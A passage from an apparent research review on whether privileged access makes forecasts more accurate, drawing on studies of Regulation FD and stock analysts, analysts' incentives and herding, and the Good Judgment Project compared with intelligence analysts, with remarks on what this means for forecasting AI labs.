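| Worst quarter | 0.30% | 0.42% |

Before the ban, the groups still ranked in the order expected from their earlier records. Afterwards, their accuracy did not differ significantly. The analysts who had been most accurate probably had better contacts, since they were more likely to work for a top-ten investment bank or for the bank that had taken the company public.

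Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast*, found a similar pattern. Accuracy fell overall, but the analysts who had been least accurate improved, while those who had been most accurate got worse relative to the others. Before the ban, analysts at larger brokerages and those who had followed a company for longer tended to be more accurate. Afterwards, neither brokerage size nor experience with the company helped predict accuracy.

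Some of this convergence would have happened without the ban, because the most accurate analysts in any period include some who were lucky, and their luck usually doesn't last. But in Mohanram and Sunder's table, the ranking from the late 1990s held into the months just before the ban and then disappeared, which makes it better evidence than a simple before-and-after ranking. Comparisons by brokerage size and experience are also less affected by luck, since neither depends on a lucky run of forecasts.

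Some results point the other way. Agrawal and Chadha found that analysts' rankings became slightly more stable after the ban. They suggest this could happen if companies had favoured different analysts at different times, since ending the favours would make differences in skill easier to see. *An examination of the differential impact of Regulation FD on analysts' forecast*, a 2003 master's thesis, found that statistical models became better at predicting which analysts would be most accurate. In the published version of Mohanram and Sunder's study, large brokerages lost their overall advantage, but their "all-star" analysts, whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked highly in 1999, kept theirs. Some analysts had probably relied heavily on their contacts, while others were good at the job.

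### Why the studies disagree

The ban's effects are hard to measure because of its timing. Technology shares had already crashed, and the US went into recession in March 2001. Earnings are harder to predict in a downturn, so forecasts would probably have become less accurate even without Regulation FD.

Agrawal and Chadha offered four reasons to think that the recession was not the whole explanation:

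- Errors had already risen in the quarter ending in December 2000, before the recession began.
- They were still higher after allowing for the fact that losses are harder to forecast than profits.
- Allowing for companies whose earnings had fallen by at least half made little difference.
- Errors also rose in some industries whose profits had held up. In the December quarter, for example, they rose in finance and technology, although consumer services was the only industry whose profits had fallen by 10% or more.

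The industry comparison is the most persuasive of these. The December quarter came before the recession but after technology shares had begun to crash, which had already made the outlook more uncertain. In the March 2001 quarter, errors rose mostly in industries that were in trouble, so those data can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the downturn.

Mohanram and Sunder's adjustment for falling earnings has the opposite weakness, because it could hide part of the ban's effect. Suppose private warnings cut analysts' average error from 20 cents to 10 in bad quarters but make no difference in normal quarters, when the average error is 5 cents. Before the ban, 10% of quarters are bad, so the average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 cents. After the ban, a downturn makes 40% of quarters bad, and the average error rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 cents.

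The downturn alone would have raised the average to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 cents, so the ban is responsible for the other 4 cents. A simple before-and-after comparison gives 5.5 cents. A standard regression that allows for bad quarters, but assumes the ban has the same effect in every quarter, gives only about 1.8 cents (with equal numbers of forecasts from before and after). These numbers are invented, but if managers did use private calls to warn of bad results, studies that ignore the downturn will overstate the ban's effect, and studies that adjust for the downturn but assume a constant effect may understate it.

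#### Public guidance replaced some private guidance

Companies also began to disclose more to the public. Unger reports that one news wire service carried more than ten times as many earnings guidance announcements between October 2000 and April 2001 as in the same months a year earlier. Webcasts rose from 3,000 to 11,000.

A study that finds no loss of accuracy doesn't show that private guidance was useless, because analysts may have received similar information from press releases instead. An ideal test of whether access helps would have held public information constant, but the SEC's rule was designed to increase it.

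This substitution may also explain why early forecasts suffered most. Bailey and colleagues found that companies increased voluntary disclosure only for the current quarter's earnings, so analysts forecasting further ahead lost the private conversations and gained less public information in return. The larger loss for early forecasts is still consistent with the previous section's prediction that access would help most with near-term facts, because even the early forecasts in Agrawal and Chadha's study were for earnings that companies would announce within about six months. That far ahead, managers already have internal plans and orders to go on, while the public has seen very little.

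#### Different companies and different measures

Much of the disagreement could arise because studies that require several forecasts for each company leave out many small companies, where Agrawal and colleagues found the largest effects. Small companies have fewer analysts and less press coverage, and may have had little public information to replace a manager's private advice. In *Regulation FD*, a review of the research, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) concluded that the ban did not seem to have harmed the information available about the average company but did reduce the total amount of information about small or high-technology companies.

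US exchanges switched from quoting share prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents at about the same time as the ban, which affected how prices moved from day to day. This complicates studies that infer the flow of information from share prices. Bailey and colleagues found no significant change in price volatility around earnings announcements once they allowed for the switch. The switch matters much less for studies that compare analysts' forecasts with reported earnings.

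#### Better comparison groups

The rule exempts many foreign companies whose shares trade in the US, so comparing them with US companies can help separate the ban's effect from that of events that affected the whole market. For instance, if analysts' errors rose by 3 cents for US companies and by 2 cents for exempt ones, the ban's estimated effect would be 1 cent. This works only if errors for both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which is uncertain when a recession is hitting some countries harder than others.

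*A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* (Mathew, Hughen and Ragan, 2004) compared US shares with those of companies exempt from Regulation FD. In the first quarter under the rule, prices of US shares became more volatile around earnings announcements, while those of exempt companies did not. This suggests that more of the news was reaching investors on the day of the announcement instead of leaking out beforehand, which supports the view that the ban reduced private disclosure. The result doesn't show what happened to forecast accuracy.

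Longer studies include calmer years, but also other reforms. Between 2000 and 2003, the US introduced rules on accounting and on analysts' conflicts of interest as well as Regulation FD, so neither of the following results isolates the effect of the ban on private briefings. *Did Regulation Fair Disclosure, Sox, and Other Analyst Regulations Reduce Security Mispricing?* (Lee, Strong and Zhu, 2014) found that forecasts for some US companies became more accurate after these reforms, but found no such effect for European companies. *Did analyst forecast accuracy and dispersion improve after 2002*, which covers forecasts from 1993 to 2013, found a short-run improvement, followed by lower accuracy and wider dispersion.

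The EU's Market Abuse Directive, which also restricted selective disclosure, provides a cleaner test because member states implemented it themselves, with different penalties and enforcement resources. *Anti-Selective Disclosure Regulation and Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Usefulness* (Cowan and Salotti, 2020) found that forecasts became more accurate after a country implemented the directive. The improvement was larger in countries with stricter enforcement, and increased public disclosure explained relatively little of it.

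That result counts against the view that private access necessarily improves accuracy. Perhaps European analysts had been shading their forecasts to please managers or neglecting their own research. The more skilled analysts may also have made up for more of the lost guidance than their US counterparts did. Cowan and Salotti's design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison around a single US date, because a recession is less likely to produce a pattern that follows each country's implementation and enforcement of the rules. But EU companies may have given less useful guidance in the first place, so the European result does not refute the US evidence.

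These studies suggest that private guidance helped US analysts with small companies and early forecasts. For large, widely followed companies, analysts seem to have replaced most of the guidance they lost with public announcements or their own work. The 68% rise in average errors should be read as an upper estimate of the ban's effect, since the downturn must have caused some of it.

### The Siebel ruling

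A federal judge weakened the ban, Regulation FD, in September 2005 by rejecting the SEC's case against Siebel Systems, a software company. The SEC had sued over what a Siebel official told investors in private meetings, which it argued contrasted with the company's public statements. It was the SEC's first attempt to enforce the regulation in court.

If fear of the SEC had been keeping managers quiet, they should have talked more freely after the ruling. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts* by comparing the year before the ruling with the year after. They measured how far share prices moved, in either direction, when analysts published forecasts or recommendations. A larger movement suggests that investors learned something new from the report.

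The average daily share-price movement due to analysts' reports rose by 0.09 percentage points, about an eighth of the 0.76% movement caused by the same companies' own public announcements. Price reactions to reports on exempt foreign companies did not rise significantly. Ali and colleagues also found no significant change when they repeated the test around two arbitrary dates, one before the ruling and one after it.

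The increase was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management and smaller for companies that regularly made public disclosures, which is consistent with managers saying more in private. Securities lawyers who answered the researchers' survey also thought this was happening. After the ruling, estimated selective disclosure was not significantly different from its level before Regulation FD. The effect lasted about four years and faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009.

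Some of the extra disclosure may have been legal. Managers may legally share small, immaterial details, which can be much more useful to an analyst who already knows the company well. Consistent with this, *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that the increase was smaller for new analysts and for those who had only recently started to follow a company.

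The Siebel study avoids the biggest problem with the research on the original ban, because there was no recession in 2005. It also examines a change in the opposite direction, and unrelated events are unlikely to have reduced private disclosure in 2000, increased it in 2005 and reduced it again in 2009.

However, it measures how investors reacted to analysts' reports, not how accurate the reports were. Investors might react more strongly because they believe that analysts have inside information again. The additional disclosure was also more likely to contain good news, which managers may have preferred to share privately because over-optimistic public statements can lead to lawsuits. The reports could therefore be both more informative and slightly too optimistic. The ruling is good evidence that access gives forecasters information, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

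### How far the results apply to AI

Managers largely knew the number analysts were asking them about. When an analyst makes a late forecast of quarterly earnings, much of the quarter's business has already happened, and managers can see the results so far in the company's internal accounts. Managers can also influence earnings by choosing when to book some costs and sales, and they have a reason to hit the figure they have led analysts to expect.

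Forecasts of a lab's recent revenue or its next release date are similar to the forecasts these analysts made. Access could improve them even more than it improved forecasts for the average large company, because a privately owned lab need not publish quarterly accounts and outsiders therefore have less information. Small and high-technology companies, where the ban reduced analysts' accuracy most, are probably a better guide to AI labs than large manufacturers are.

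The studies are much weaker evidence about forecasts of what AI will be able to do several years from now. They cover forecasts of earnings that companies would report within months, and analysts found out every quarter how wrong they had been. A lab has nothing comparable to a company's internal accounts for a model it hasn't trained yet. Knowing the lab's plans may still make forecasts more accurate, but we can't tell how much from studies of earnings forecasts.

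Forecasts of catastrophic risk are even less like earnings forecasts. A lab may know about a dangerous test result before anyone else, and that would be valuable evidence about one of its models. But nobody at the lab has already seen most of the outcome, as a finance director has already seen most of the final earnings figure.

Regulation FD also took private guidance away from analysts who had years of experience and could look for substitutes. Some visited docks and shops, and companies published more information. Outside forecasters who lost a lab's briefings could still test its public models, follow its job advertisements and talk to its customers, but they couldn't count on the lab to publish what it used to tell them privately. Their accuracy might therefore suffer more than the analysts' did.

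In Mohanram and Sunder's study, the best analysts kept their lead while managers could brief them in private, and lost it in the first months after the ban. Someone who forecasts AI well while working at a lab may similarly owe part of their record to privileged access, so that record may be a poor guide to how well they will forecast after leaving.

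## What analysts gave in return for access, and how far they copied one another

Before Regulation FD, a manager who disliked an analyst's report could stop returning the analyst's calls, cancel a meeting or refuse to answer their questions on a conference call, according to the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

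Matsumoto and Shuping Chen could not listen to the calls, so they looked for signs of them in analysts' accuracy. Besides forecasting earnings, analysts recommend buying, holding or selling a company's shares. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, used about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. They compared the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts, relative to other analysts' forecasts, before and after a recommendation. Accuracy improved more after an upgrade than after a downgrade, as would be expected if managers rewarded good ratings with information.

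Favourable analysts' relative accuracy rises after they upgrade a company, and the difference between upgrades and downgrades appeared only before Regulation FD took effect in October 2000. Analysts may cover companies they like and know those companies best. That would explain why favourable analysts are more accurate in general, but not this rise, and liking a company should have helped just as much after October 2000. Close study before an upgrade could also improve later forecasts, but close study can lead to a downgrade too, and it wouldn't explain the timing.

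Only the last 20 months of the study's nearly nine-year sample came after the ban, so managers may have continued to give rewards too small for the study to detect.

### Forecasts that suited managers

Managers seem to prefer analysts' forecasts that start too high, which supports the share price, and then fall low enough for the company to beat. Companies usually let executives sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement, when beating the forecast has just helped the price.

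Ke and Yu looked for this high-then-low pattern in annual forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000. They found it in 26% of nearly 229,000 observations, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They ranked the analysts covering each company by the accuracy of their final forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Analysts who went from high to low scored 6.5 points more than the rest, after adjustments for experience, workload and forecast date. For a company with 21 analysts, roughly the sample average, that is a little over one place in the ranking.

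These analysts were also more likely to keep their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they left the forecast database for good or moved from a large brokerage to a small one. In an average year 15% did, though some may have left for something better. Analysts who showed the high-then-low pattern at an extra 25% of the companies they covered were about 1 percentage point less likely to be fired, with accuracy held constant. A one-standard-deviation difference in accuracy changed the chance by 3.9 points, so accuracy protected analysts considerably more than the high-then-low pattern did.

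Investment banking doesn't seem to explain the results, because the results were no weaker at brokerages with no banking business to win. Controlling for the accuracy of analysts' first forecasts didn't change the results, which is evidence against these analysts simply being better from the start.

But they may have been better at updating their forecasts. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents per share and two analysts first forecast 110. One follows the bad news closely and finishes at 99, while the other finishes at 105. The first analyst is more accurate and shows the high-then-low pattern without having done anyone a favour. However, analysts who went from too low to too high also crossed the actual figure, and they were no more accurate than those who stayed too low throughout, which counts against this explanation.

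If access explains the advantage, the advantage should be larger where managers have more to gain and where private information is more useful. It was only slightly larger. Analysts with the high-then-low pattern scored 7.6 points more than others at companies where executives were selling many shares and earnings were hard to predict, and 6.1 points more at companies with neither feature. Either managers almost everywhere rewarded the pattern, or much of the advantage had another cause. Ke and Yu warn that they have found associations, which may have explanations nobody has thought of.

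Analysts can also please managers without making their earnings forecasts worse. *It's Showtime* (2015) studied analysts who get to ask the first questions on companies' earnings calls, a sign of special access. These analysts showed larger strategic gaps between their recommendations and their forecasts. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within months, but a "buy" recommendation is a looser judgment. A forecaster who wants to stay accurate and keep access can therefore limit flattery to the judgments readers are least likely to check.

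### What private contact still gave after 2000

The ban did not stop analysts from talking to managers. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent a survey to 3,341 sell-side analysts, and 365 took part. The respondents regarded private phone calls with managers as extremely valuable and said private contact helped them produce their earnings forecasts. It is less clear whether this contact made the forecasts more accurate.

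One large company listed on the New York Stock Exchange let a researcher study its senior managers' private contacts with sell-side analysts. An executive assistant logged every contact from November 2010 to October 2011. There were 75, mostly phone calls. Soltes (2013), in *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, compared analysts' forecasts on the day of the contact with their next updates. The average error fell from 3.8% to 3.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

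Analysts took 26 days on average to publish the update, which suggests that they had rarely heard anything urgent. Those who updated within a week improved more, from 4.0% to 3.4%, but the result was only marginally significant. The comparison also lacks a control group, and forecasts tend to improve anyway as the announcement approaches, so contact with managers may not have caused even these small gains.

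A larger study, *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014), covered 2,749 conferences held between 2004 and 2010 at which brokerages hosted companies' managers. The host's analysts often moderate the questions and lead private meetings with clients, and they may see managers at dinner or on the golf course. Analysts from rival brokerages rarely attend. In the three months after a conference, the host's earnings forecasts for a company that had attended were 5% more accurate than those of other brokerages, for example with an average error of 19 cents per share instead of 20.

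Brokerages that host conferences are more likely to be large and to have highly ranked analysts, so their forecasts might have been more accurate anyway. But Green and colleagues found no significant advantage outside those three months. When they compared forecasts for the same company and year, the advantage after conferences was still between 4.2% and 4.7%, and it barely changed when they also allowed for differences between individual analysts. This is fairly good evidence that the meetings helped.

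The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A fall from 3.8% to 3.6% is a relative improvement of about 5%. Soltes had only 173 pairs of forecasts, too few to distinguish such a small effect from chance, while Green and colleagues had more than 350,000 forecasts. Analysts may also notice things at conferences that they would miss on the phone, such as body language, and conferences made up less than 5% of the private contacts in Soltes's log.

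#### How lawful contact can help

A company may legally review an analyst's financial model and correct mistakes about its past results. Managers can also explain news they have already published, and 43% of the contacts in Soltes's log took place within 72 hours of an announcement. Private contact gave analysts access to 15 executives, including the heads of regions and product lines, compared with four on the public calls. One research director at a brokerage told Soltes that divisional managers were the best source because they knew the details and were less polished.

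Asking in private also keeps a good question from rivals. All four research directors Soltes interviewed warned against asking the most valuable questions on a public call, where every other analyst would hear them.

Analysts also want access for reasons other than forecasting. In Soltes's log, five analysts arranged events at which 93 investors met the company's managers one to one. Investors value such introductions and may reward the brokerage with more trades. Accurate forecasts have relatively little direct effect on analysts' pay, according to *Despite regulations financial analysts say private calls executives are essential*, the Fox School of Business's summary of the survey by Brown and colleagues. Industry knowledge affected pay most, followed by clients' votes. How much people value access is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves their forecasts.

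#### Did analysts still have to be kind?

The company in Soltes's study had an internal policy that managers would not travel with analysts who rated it unfavourably, visit investors with them or take part in their events. About 80% of the recommendations in the sample were "buy" or "strong buy", and the rest were neutral. Because none were negative, Soltes could not test whether the company punished anyone under the policy. The policy may have discouraged negative ratings, or analysts may have liked the company.

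Green and colleagues found no significant sign that conference hosts were more optimistic than other analysts, even just after a conference. However, their measure compares analysts forecasting the same company in the same month, so it would not detect bias if every analyst raised their forecasts by the same amount to remain welcome.

Buy-side analysts work for investment funds and write reports for their colleagues, not the public. IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014) quotes one who says that some of them don't want to deal with managers at all, because friendship might bias their view of the company. Sell-side analysts can't easily avoid managers when their clients expect introductions to them.

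### Telling copying from shared information

Analysts can also shift their forecasts towards one another's, and inexperienced ones have the most reason to. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000) that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

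In Ke and Yu's data, about two thirds of the fired analysts were in the second to fifth years of their careers. But across all analysts, boldness had no significant effect on firing after controlling for accuracy. The penalty for boldness may therefore fall mainly on newcomers.

Analysts can stay close to the consensus without copying it. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company is 100 cents per share, and a new analyst's own research points to 110. If that research is unreliable and deserves 20% of the weight, the analyst's honest forecast is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102. An experienced analyst whose research also points to 110 but deserves 60% of the weight should forecast 106. Both forecasts are honest, and the newcomer's is closer to the consensus because their research is less reliable. Analysts who all read the same press release will also agree without copying anyone.

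The direction of forecast errors is better evidence of copying than the distance from the consensus. If 102 is the analyst's honest middle estimate, actual earnings should exceed it about half the time. If the analyst believed 106 but published 102 to stay close to the consensus, actual earnings should exceed 102 more than half the time. When analysts do the same with forecasts below the consensus, actual earnings should fall short of the published forecast more than half the time.

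To test for herding, researchers have to look at forecasts both above and below the consensus, because an unexpectedly good year can push earnings above nearly everyone's forecast. Averaging the results from the two sides largely cancels this out. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati built such a test in *Who Herds?* (2006) and found that analysts tended to do the opposite of herding, publishing forecasts further from the consensus than their private information justified.

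In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (2005), Michael Clement and Senyo Tse classified a revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Bold forecasts were more accurate, and they came more often from experienced analysts, those at large brokerages and those with good records. The errors in herding forecasts were also more predictable, as they would be if analysts had held back some of what they knew.

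Ke and Yu found that bolder analysts were less accurate, but unlike Clement and Tse, they measured boldness as the distance between an analyst's first forecast of the year and the average of other analysts' forecasts. A forecast can be far from that average because the analyst knows something or because the analyst is badly informed. Clement and Tse counted a forecast as bold only if it was a fresh move away from the crowd, which analysts are more likely to make when they have learned something new. Neither result means that a forecaster could become more accurate by being bolder on purpose.

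Across these studies, some analysts, especially newcomers, probably kept their forecasts closer to the consensus than their own views were, while the typical analyst exaggerated any difference from it. Concern for reputation can lead analysts to do either. They have a reason to exaggerate because an analyst who only repeats the consensus gives clients little reason to pay attention.

#### Who moves first

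Timing gives another clue. Green and colleagues used a leader-follower ratio, which compares the gaps before and after a forecast:

Leader-follower ratio = days since the two previous forecasts, added together / days until the next two forecasts, added together

Suppose other analysts published forecasts 8 and 12 days before an analyst's own, and two more followed 1 and 3 days after it. The ratio is (8 + 12)/(1 + 3) = 5, so the analyst seems to have set off a round of revisions. An analyst who publishes just after two others, and whom nobody follows for weeks, has a ratio well below 1. A high ratio doesn't prove that anyone copied, because the analyst may only have reacted faster than the others to the same public news.

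Conference hosts had higher ratios than other analysts, especially in the three months after a conference. Their recommendations also moved share prices more. After adjustments for differences between analysts and companies, an upgrade by a recent host raised the price by about 0.7 percentage points more than an upgrade by a brokerage with no hosting relationship. The extra rise didn't reverse over the next three months. A recommendation that only repeated other people's views should have had little effect, so hosts probably had something new to tell investors.

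If other analysts then adjusted their forecasts to match the hosts', they got some of the hosts' information second-hand. The 5% difference in accuracy would understate how much the meetings helped, because it compares hosts with analysts who had learned from them.

### Which incentives AI forecasters share

Several of the pressures on analysts have counterparts in AI, though some are stronger and others are missing.

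| Incentive | Stock analysts | AI forecasters with access |
|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Managers could cut off critics | Labs can do the same to evaluators and journalists |
| Equity | Managers sold shares and wanted helpful forecasts | Lab staff may own shares in the company themselves |
| Employment | A brokerage employed the analyst | Staff work for the lab, but outside evaluators do not |
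| Reputation | Clients and employers compared analysts with one another | Colleagues and readers judge forecasters, usually without scores |
| Client votes and banking business | Could affect pay | No close equivalent for most forecasters |
| Regular scoring | Every quarter | Rare, especially for long-range forecasts |

Continued access probably matters more in AI than in stock analysis. The average analyst in Soltes's sample covered more than 17 companies, while there are only a few frontier labs. Regulation FD also doesn't apply to privately owned labs, so they can legally brief only the people who are friendly to them. The rewards that Chen and Matsumoto found before October 2000 are therefore a better guide to AI than the lack of clear evidence for such rewards afterwards.

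Equity and employment put more direct pressure on lab staff than on analysts. In Ke and Yu's account, executives who planned to sell shares wanted analysts to help them. Lab employees who forecast rapid progress may hold shares themselves and may also depend on the lab for a salary. An embedded evaluator with another employer and no shares avoids both pressures, but still needs the lab's permission to come back.

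Most AI forecasters have no clients whose votes affect their pay and no banking business to win. A privately owned lab also has no quarterly earnings target to beat, so it gains little from the slightly low final forecasts that managers of public companies liked.

The lack of scoring for AI forecasts is probably the most important difference. Analysts had to please company managers while staying accurate, because brokerages fired inaccurate analysts more often. Even analysts who skewed their forecasts had to make their final ones close to the actual figure. A person who predicts superintelligence in 2032, or a 5% chance of catastrophe, can stay employed and well regarded for years before anyone can tell whether the forecast was good.

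## Intelligence analysts with secret information compared with outsiders

Intelligence analysts can see information that the public cannot, and for several years the US government scored some of their forecasts. Between 2010 and 2020 it sponsored two systems for pooling forecasts of world events (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). One was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network that only government analysts could use. The other came out of a four-year tournament between outside teams, funded by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The most accurate team was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers worked without secret information.

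No published data directly compare the project's superforecasters, its most accurate volunteers, with analysts who had classified information, despite a widely repeated claim that the superforecasters beat those analysts by 30%.

### Where the 30% figure came from

On November 1, 2013, the columnist David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed* that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. In April 2014, The Washington Times (2014) relayed an NPR report that the best 1% of the project's 3,000 volunteers were 30% more accurate than people with classified information. One of them, a pharmacist named Elaine Rich, told NPR that her research consisted of a few Google searches.

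Ignatius's version compares the best outsiders with the average insider. Those outsiders would probably have done better even if the two groups had been equally good overall, because the best members of a group outperform its average.

Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and three co-authors made a more careful comparison in 2015. They used 139 questions that both the analysts' market and the Good Judgment Project had forecast between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. They calculated a Brier score, where lower is better, for each day a question was open, then averaged over the days and then over the questions. The analysts' market scored about 0.23, and the project's best method scored about 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

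Ignatius is very unlikely to have relied on these results. Fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the project. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous year's forecasts, but they don't know. Much of the information about the analysts' market is still classified, so outsiders can't check the original figure.

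Later writers treated the two results as one. In 2017, members of the project cited Goldstein's study as evidence that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. But a Good Judgment representative later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

### A market against a tuned average

The outsiders' score of 0.15 came from an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which drew on probabilities that thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters had given in surveys. The algorithm took recent forecasts from a selection of these people and gave more weight to forecasters with better records, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing.

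Extremizing can help because a plain average doesn't fully use the forecasters' combined evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters with unrelated evidence each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, and arrive at 84%. An algorithm can make roughly the same correction without new information about the event.

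The analysts had no such algorithm. They used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the market price served as the group's probability. A market like this needs frequent trading. If an analyst reads an important cable on Monday but doesn't trade until Friday, the price won't reflect that information until then. Secrecy makes this worse by limiting who can trade.

The main critics of the 30% claim are technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research. They argue that the different ways of combining forecasts explain part of the gap. Goldstein's study also scored the outsiders' forecasts in other ways, and the result depended heavily on the choice:

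| How the project combined outsiders' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |

The fairest of the three comparisons is between the two markets, and it shows no clear winner. According to a description of the results quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%. The superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin, which is consistent with the two markets being about equally accurate.

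Goldstein and his co-authors chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results of about twenty methods, which would normally make the chosen method look more accurate than it is. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably made little difference.

The scoring may have favoured the outsiders too. Averaging over the days a question is open gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of events that could happen early. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event will happen at the end of the first day, and that otherwise it won't happen at all in the 100 days the question is open. If it happens, the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast is only a hundredth of the score. A forecaster who gives probability p on the first day therefore expects a score of

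0.5 × (1 − p)² + 0.5 × p²/100

which is lowest when p is about 99%, although the honest forecast is 50%. Real questions are rarely this extreme. Still, the project rewarded its survey forecasters by this measure, while both markets used a different rule that doesn't create the problem.

#### Good Judgment's reply

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that their company's website had added to the confusion. They defend the 34.7% figure as an accurate statement about the project's best methods. They also infer that a superforecaster market would presumably have beaten the analysts' market. Their evidence is that the All Surveys Logit algorithm beat the analysts' market in one year, and that the project's superforecaster-only market the following year did not differ significantly from the algorithm in accuracy.

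That is plausible, though the absence of a significant difference doesn't establish that two methods are equally good, and the questions changed from year to year. A win for superforecasters would also be weak evidence about the value of secret information, because the project promoted about 2% of its volunteers each year based on their records, while the analysts' market included whoever chose to trade.

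The tournament suggests that method and recruitment can make a large difference to accuracy without secret information. The Good Judgment Project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the four other academic and industry teams. All five teams were outsiders, and the project's leads over the other four were at least as large as its lead over the analysts.

#### How much secret information the analysts used

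If the two markets were about equally accurate, access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage on these questions. That doesn't show that secrets are useless. The analysts may have needed their extra information just to make up for thin trading, and many of them may have had no relevant secrets. A commenter on the Arb Research review, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered many subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble as a break from work, with little more relevant information than an outsider.

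technicalities and colleagues found only one study that set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts, an unpublished one, in which the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. It compared expertise rather than access to secrets, but it is another case where the gap nearly disappeared once both sides had the benefit of a crowd.

### Comparing cleared analysts with one another

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with 41 intelligence reports from October 2012 to May 2014. Each report gave the joint view of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. Both the market's participants and the reports' analysts had secret information, so having it cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them.

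The intelligence reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers. Stastny and Lehner turned the reports' forecasts into 99 questions and posted them on the prediction market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability that each report implied. These estimates differed from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market's probabilities on the same days.

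Newer information doesn't seem to explain the market's lead. The market did have some, because each report's questions were posted at least 13 days after it was published. An advantage from fresher news should have grown with the delay, but the lead was largest, at 0.170, for questions posted within 35 days and only 0.017 for those posted after more than 50 days. The readers' second estimates, which took account of recent events, still had an average error of 0.394.

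Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to give a probability of around 70%, eight happened. Of the 15 events with a market probability of around 70%, four happened.

The comparison is weakest where readers had to convert the reports' words into numbers. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what the same report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the readers had largely substituted their own opinions. The accuracy of readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, although there were only five readers. Some correlation would exist anyway, because both forecasts concern the same event.

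Mandel also scored the readers' personal forecasts, made before they opened the reports. Their average Brier score was 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five analysts working alone did about as well as a market with hundreds of regular traders, which makes it harder to attribute the market's lead over the reports to the wisdom of crowds. The reports may have looked worse only because extracting a probability from careful prose is difficult.

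#### Before and after reading

The same study also comes closer to testing the effect of access, because the readers gave their own probability for each event before and after reading the restricted report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, which is not a significant difference. In Mandel's figures, though, their average Brier score fell by 23%, from 0.194 to 0.150, so the improvements seem to have been larger than the declines.

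Part of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The readers were also experienced analysts who already had access to other restricted material, so the comparison measures the value of one more report rather than the value of access as a whole.

Readers usually moved their forecasts towards what the report implied, which made them more accurate about as often as it made them less accurate. They moved the other way 37 times, and 32 of those changes improved their accuracy. One reader started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Stastny and Lehner infer that the readers learned from the reports' analysis of what was driving events, even when they rejected the conclusions. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a person with access may do better to study the evidence than to adopt the accompanying forecast.

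### The Canadian record

The best evidence that cleared analysts can forecast well comes from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that the unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, such as a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

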